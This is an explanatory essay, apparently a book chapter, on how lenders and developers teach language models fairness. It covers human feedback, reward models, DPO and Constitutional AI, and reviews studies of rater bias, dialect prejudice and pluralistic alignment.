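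These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify using a model that the lender knows to be biased. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that human involvement can introduce errors into accurate or fair outputs and rarely produces better results than AI alone. Walter (2023), writing while the Act was still a proposal, recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. A lender could run such a test by randomly assigning past applications with known outcomes to officers who see the model's recommendations and officers who don't, then comparing both sets of decisions with the model's. If the officers widen the gap or approve fewer people who would repay, the lender has to change the review process or the model before presenting their involvement as a safeguard.

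## Teaching language models what people consider fair

A lender may also use a language model to explain rejections or answer customers' questions. It writes open-ended text instead of giving a yes or no. People can judge whether that text is fair, but their judgements affect the model less directly than a mark on the nurse's file does.

### Two routes from a judgement to a model

One way to teach a language model what people consider fair is to train it on which answers people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

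1. People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and gives each answer a score.
3. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody judges anything in this step.

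Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same formula.

The other method starts from written principles. In Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic developed, people write a list of rules called a constitution. A language model then compares pairs of answers using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices guide the training.

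On the first route, raters teach the model what they consider fair whenever they prefer one answer because the other seems prejudiced. The instructions to raters, which Ouyang and colleagues wrote themselves, also influence what the model learns about fairness. On the second route, the wording of a principle expresses a view of fairness, which then applies to every comparison that uses the principle.

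A rater's choice between two answers from a language model gives less information about fairness than a reviewer's mark on a loan decision. The reviewer can mark a rejection as unfair, but a rater who sees two demeaning answers can only pick the less demeaning one. That choice also reflects the rater's view of the answers' accuracy, tone and length.

Fairness is also harder to measure in a language model's answers than in loan decisions, because there is often no acceptance rate to compare between groups and no later repayment to show who was right. Researchers can change a detail such as the customer's gender and compare the two answers, much as FairAware flips an attribute. But someone has to judge whether two differently worded paragraphs are equally helpful and respectful, and some questions need different answers for different people.

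### Eighty votes to twenty

Suppose a customer asks the lender's assistant why foreign workers are refused loans more often. Answer A is short and blames the workers for planning poorly. Answer B is longer and explains that they have had less time to build a credit history in the country. Of 100 raters, 80 are citizens, who prefer A because it is quicker to read. The other 20 are foreign workers, who find A demeaning and prefer B.

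A reward model fitted to the pooled votes has to predict an 80% preference for A, so

r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

The model learns that A is better by 1.39 points. The score doesn't record who objected, or that the citizens had a mild preference while the foreign workers felt insulted.

The third step can then exaggerate the majority's view. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training finds the best balance, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(1.39/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the original model could give only these two answers and was equally likely to give either.

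| Penalty strength β | Odds of A to B after training | Share of customers who get A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority that a text particularly affects. If each foreign worker's vote counted four times, the two answers would tie. Counting it five times would reduce A's share at a β of 0.5 from 94% to 39%. As in jury learning, someone has to choose the weight and know which raters belong to the group. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, who agreed about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. With a single rater per comparison, the developer would not see that people disagreed about A.

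In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured this kind of exaggeration with 60 simulated raters. Every answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. The researchers programmed the raters to favour, on average, names associated with women and with Black people. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with Black people won about 67% of the votes. A small language model signed with such names 52% of the time before DPO and 99% of the time afterwards. Because the model started near balance and the researchers planted the bias, the experiment isolates the effect of the raters' preferences, but it doesn't show the effect of real people's preferences.

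Ferrara and colleagues also proved that votes cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality. If raters prefer one kind of answer by 1 point, those answers may be 1 point better, or they may be as good as the others and every rater biased by 1 point. Both explanations predict the same votes. The votes show how raters differ, so they could reveal that citizens and foreign workers disagree about A, but not which group is biased.

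Their remedy adds a bias term for an attribute, which absorbs the raters' shared preference and keeps it out of the language model. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the simulation. The developer has to name the attribute in advance, and a program has to be able to detect it in the text, which is easy for a signature but much harder for a demeaning tone. By default, the method also preserves any bias the model had before training.

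### Less toxic, but no less biased

In the first large evaluation of InstructGPT, raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, even though it was no less biased. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

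Ouyang and colleagues tested for bias with modified versions of two datasets, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which contain pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype. A model that assigns both sentences equal probability gets the best score, 1 bit of entropy. A 90 to 10 split scores 0.47, whether it favours the stereotype or its opposite. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3, and its main version scored worse when told to be respectful. The researchers found that the instructed models generally assigned a higher probability to the sentence they favoured, whether or not it was stereotyped.

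InstructGPT and GPT-3 had the same architecture and differed only in that InstructGPT was also trained on example answers and rankings from people. Comparing them therefore shows the combined effect of the answers and rankings, but not of the rankings alone.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standardised American English and asked what the writer was like. One pair of tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also asked the models directly about African Americans. Crowd workers rated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), and the researchers used these ratings to score the stereotypes in the models' answers.

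| Average rating of the associated adjectives | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

With human feedback, the direct answers became much more favourable, while the change for dialect could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that this feedback widens the discrepancy between open and hidden prejudice. The gap did grow, from 1.37 to 2.08, because the open stereotypes became more favourable, not because the hidden ones got worse.

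Hidden biases could still do harm. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the tested models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardised English. A lender that used a language model to read applicants' letters could have the same problem without recording their race.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which may differ in other ways besides human feedback. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a tighter comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that shared the same initial training. Only one had also gone through post-training, the later stage that includes learning from preferences. When asked how far it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons, the version without post-training gave biased answers 49.6%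 of the time, compared with 8.1% for the post-trained version. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the version without post-training linked "black" to the negative word 64.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the post-trained version. Random matching would give 50%.

Post-training therefore reduced one bias and increased the other, but the experiment can't show that human feedback alone caused either change. Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained model tended to treat "black" as a colour when the context was ambiguous. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, its biased matches fell to 38.5%. The researchers think the model fails to recognise race, which leaves its safeguards inactive. But much of the 91.4% may instead reflect what English speakers associate with the colour. The results are a reason not to rely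 on direct questions about race, but they don't show that post-training made the model more prejudiced in ordinary conversations.

### Reward models that react to who is asking

Reward models can treat groups differently before any language model learns from them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples with a known preferred answer, and tested them again after a program had translated the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 were less accurate at picking the preferred answer in the translated version, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, somebody asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translated version it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

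Most of the models also gave the translated texts lower scores, but this may be partly because the translation program can produce unnatural sentences. On 2,365 pairs of texts with human-written African American English, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, so they also differed from what reward models normally score. The evidence of lower accuracy is stronger than the evidence of generally lower scores for the dialect, though both depend heavily on the translations.

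All 17 reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American English. Whether this is unfair depends on what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect to be less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They argue that speakers should have the power to decide how such systems use their language.

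In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of training a language model towards a reward model's scores. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white). They fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that did not mention people, then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs that should get the same answer. Its answers earned higher rewards but differed more by race and gender. The model became worse on all four of the study's measures of equal treatment, which covered the substance of the advice, the abilities it assumed, its tone and any unnecessary comments about identity.

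The reward model contributed to this. It tended to give the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. The training method could not correct the difference because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list for men, training can raise the scores of both sets of answers while making them less alike.

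Demir and colleagues' best remedy compares the two sets of answers under one prompt. Suppose the answers written for a woman score 5.0 under her prompt, and those written for a man score 5.9 under his. If the man's answers, with the pronouns changed, score 5.6 under her prompt, then 0.3 of the gap comes from the prompt and 0.6 from the answers. Training penalises the 0.6. The penalty slowed the growth of unequal treatment and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but the trained model still treated people less equally than the original did. The original is not a very attractive target, though, because it treated people alike partly by being unhelpful to everyone.

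Another remedy made the model's next-word predictions similar for both prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers, but in longer answers the model inserted short phrases about people's identity. A lender that tested its assistant only with yes-or-no questions would miss these phrases.

The experiment used a ready-made reward model, so it cannot show whether the bias came from the raters, the choice of examples or the language model that the reward model was built on. AI models also scored the open-ended answers, so it is unknown whether people would notice the same differences. The researchers had to decide, with advice from experts, which pairs should get the same answer, and they call those decisions contestable.

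In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) instead correct the reward model first, by training it under demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness constraints. They report less bias and fewer harmful outputs, with no loss of quality, and prove that fairness in the reward model carries over to the language model. The developer still has to choose the constraint, and so faces the same conflicts between fairness measures as lenders do.

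### Does it matter who the raters are?

A developer cannot give foreign workers' votes more weight without knowing which raters are foreign workers, and many preference datasets include little information about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. Its 1,500 participants include samples that represent the populations of Britain and the United States.

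Better records of the raters don't help if the answers they choose between are too similar. If both answers blame foreign workers for their rejections, a rater who disagrees can't show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that 21 leading language models expressed much less varied preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. The researchers therefore built a new dataset, Community Alignment, to capture preferences that standard collection methods miss.

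In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether using different raters changes the model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, each judging five from a shared pool of 1,761. Raters disagreed about the same answer in about 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did.

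The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, using seven underlying models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

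This is the most direct evidence here that the choice of raters affects a language model, because the training method and the number of ratings stayed the same. It provides little evidence about whether the model became fairer, because although people rated stereotyping, the researchers trained and tested the models only on toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a model trained on women's ratings does not represent a view that women share.

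How the researchers combined the ratings seemed to matter more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority's rating for each answer. Some of that advantage may come from more training data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers. Even so, a lender that reduces the 80 and 20 votes to a single label for A leaves the foreign workers' objection out of the training data.

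### Principles from a thousand people

Principles let people state an objection directly, without waiting for a pair of answers that happens to reveal it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, argues that Constitutional AI has an advantage over preference ratings because the public can read and debate a constitution far more easily than thousands of choices by crowd workers.

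In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company could not track. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

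To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is only 0.45, so one group cannot easily outvote the other.

This protects groups that vote alike, which may not be the groups a rule affects. Suppose 90 of 100 participants support a rule and 10 foreign workers oppose it. If the foreign workers form their own opinion group, the score is 1 × 0 = 0 and the rule fails. If their other votes split them evenly between two opinion groups of equal size, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the rule passes. So the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule still has force.

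Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities. The researchers then tested both models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups, many of which give too little information to answer. If a question mentions a young person and an old one and asks who is forgetful, a biased model picks the old one. The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score in all nine categories, including age and race, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests.

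The comparison isolates the effect of the constitution unusually well because the researchers kept the rest of the training the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. But it doesn't show that the public writes fairer rules than developers do. The researchers had merged and reworded the participants' statements, and they trained only one model per constitution, so it is hard to know how much another training run would have changed the scores.

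The public model's lower bias score may also come partly from caution. On a separate test of political opinions, it more often declined to take a position. Declining is the right response to a BBQ question that gives too little information, so the same tendency would improve its bias score. It would be less helpful when someone needs a full answer, such as a customer asking about her rejected loan.

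That reluctance also made the model's political answers less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points. People who want an impartial chatbot may not want it to share their opinions, so this is not necessarily a failure. In their evaluation, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and they did not ask the participants whether it behaved as they had intended.
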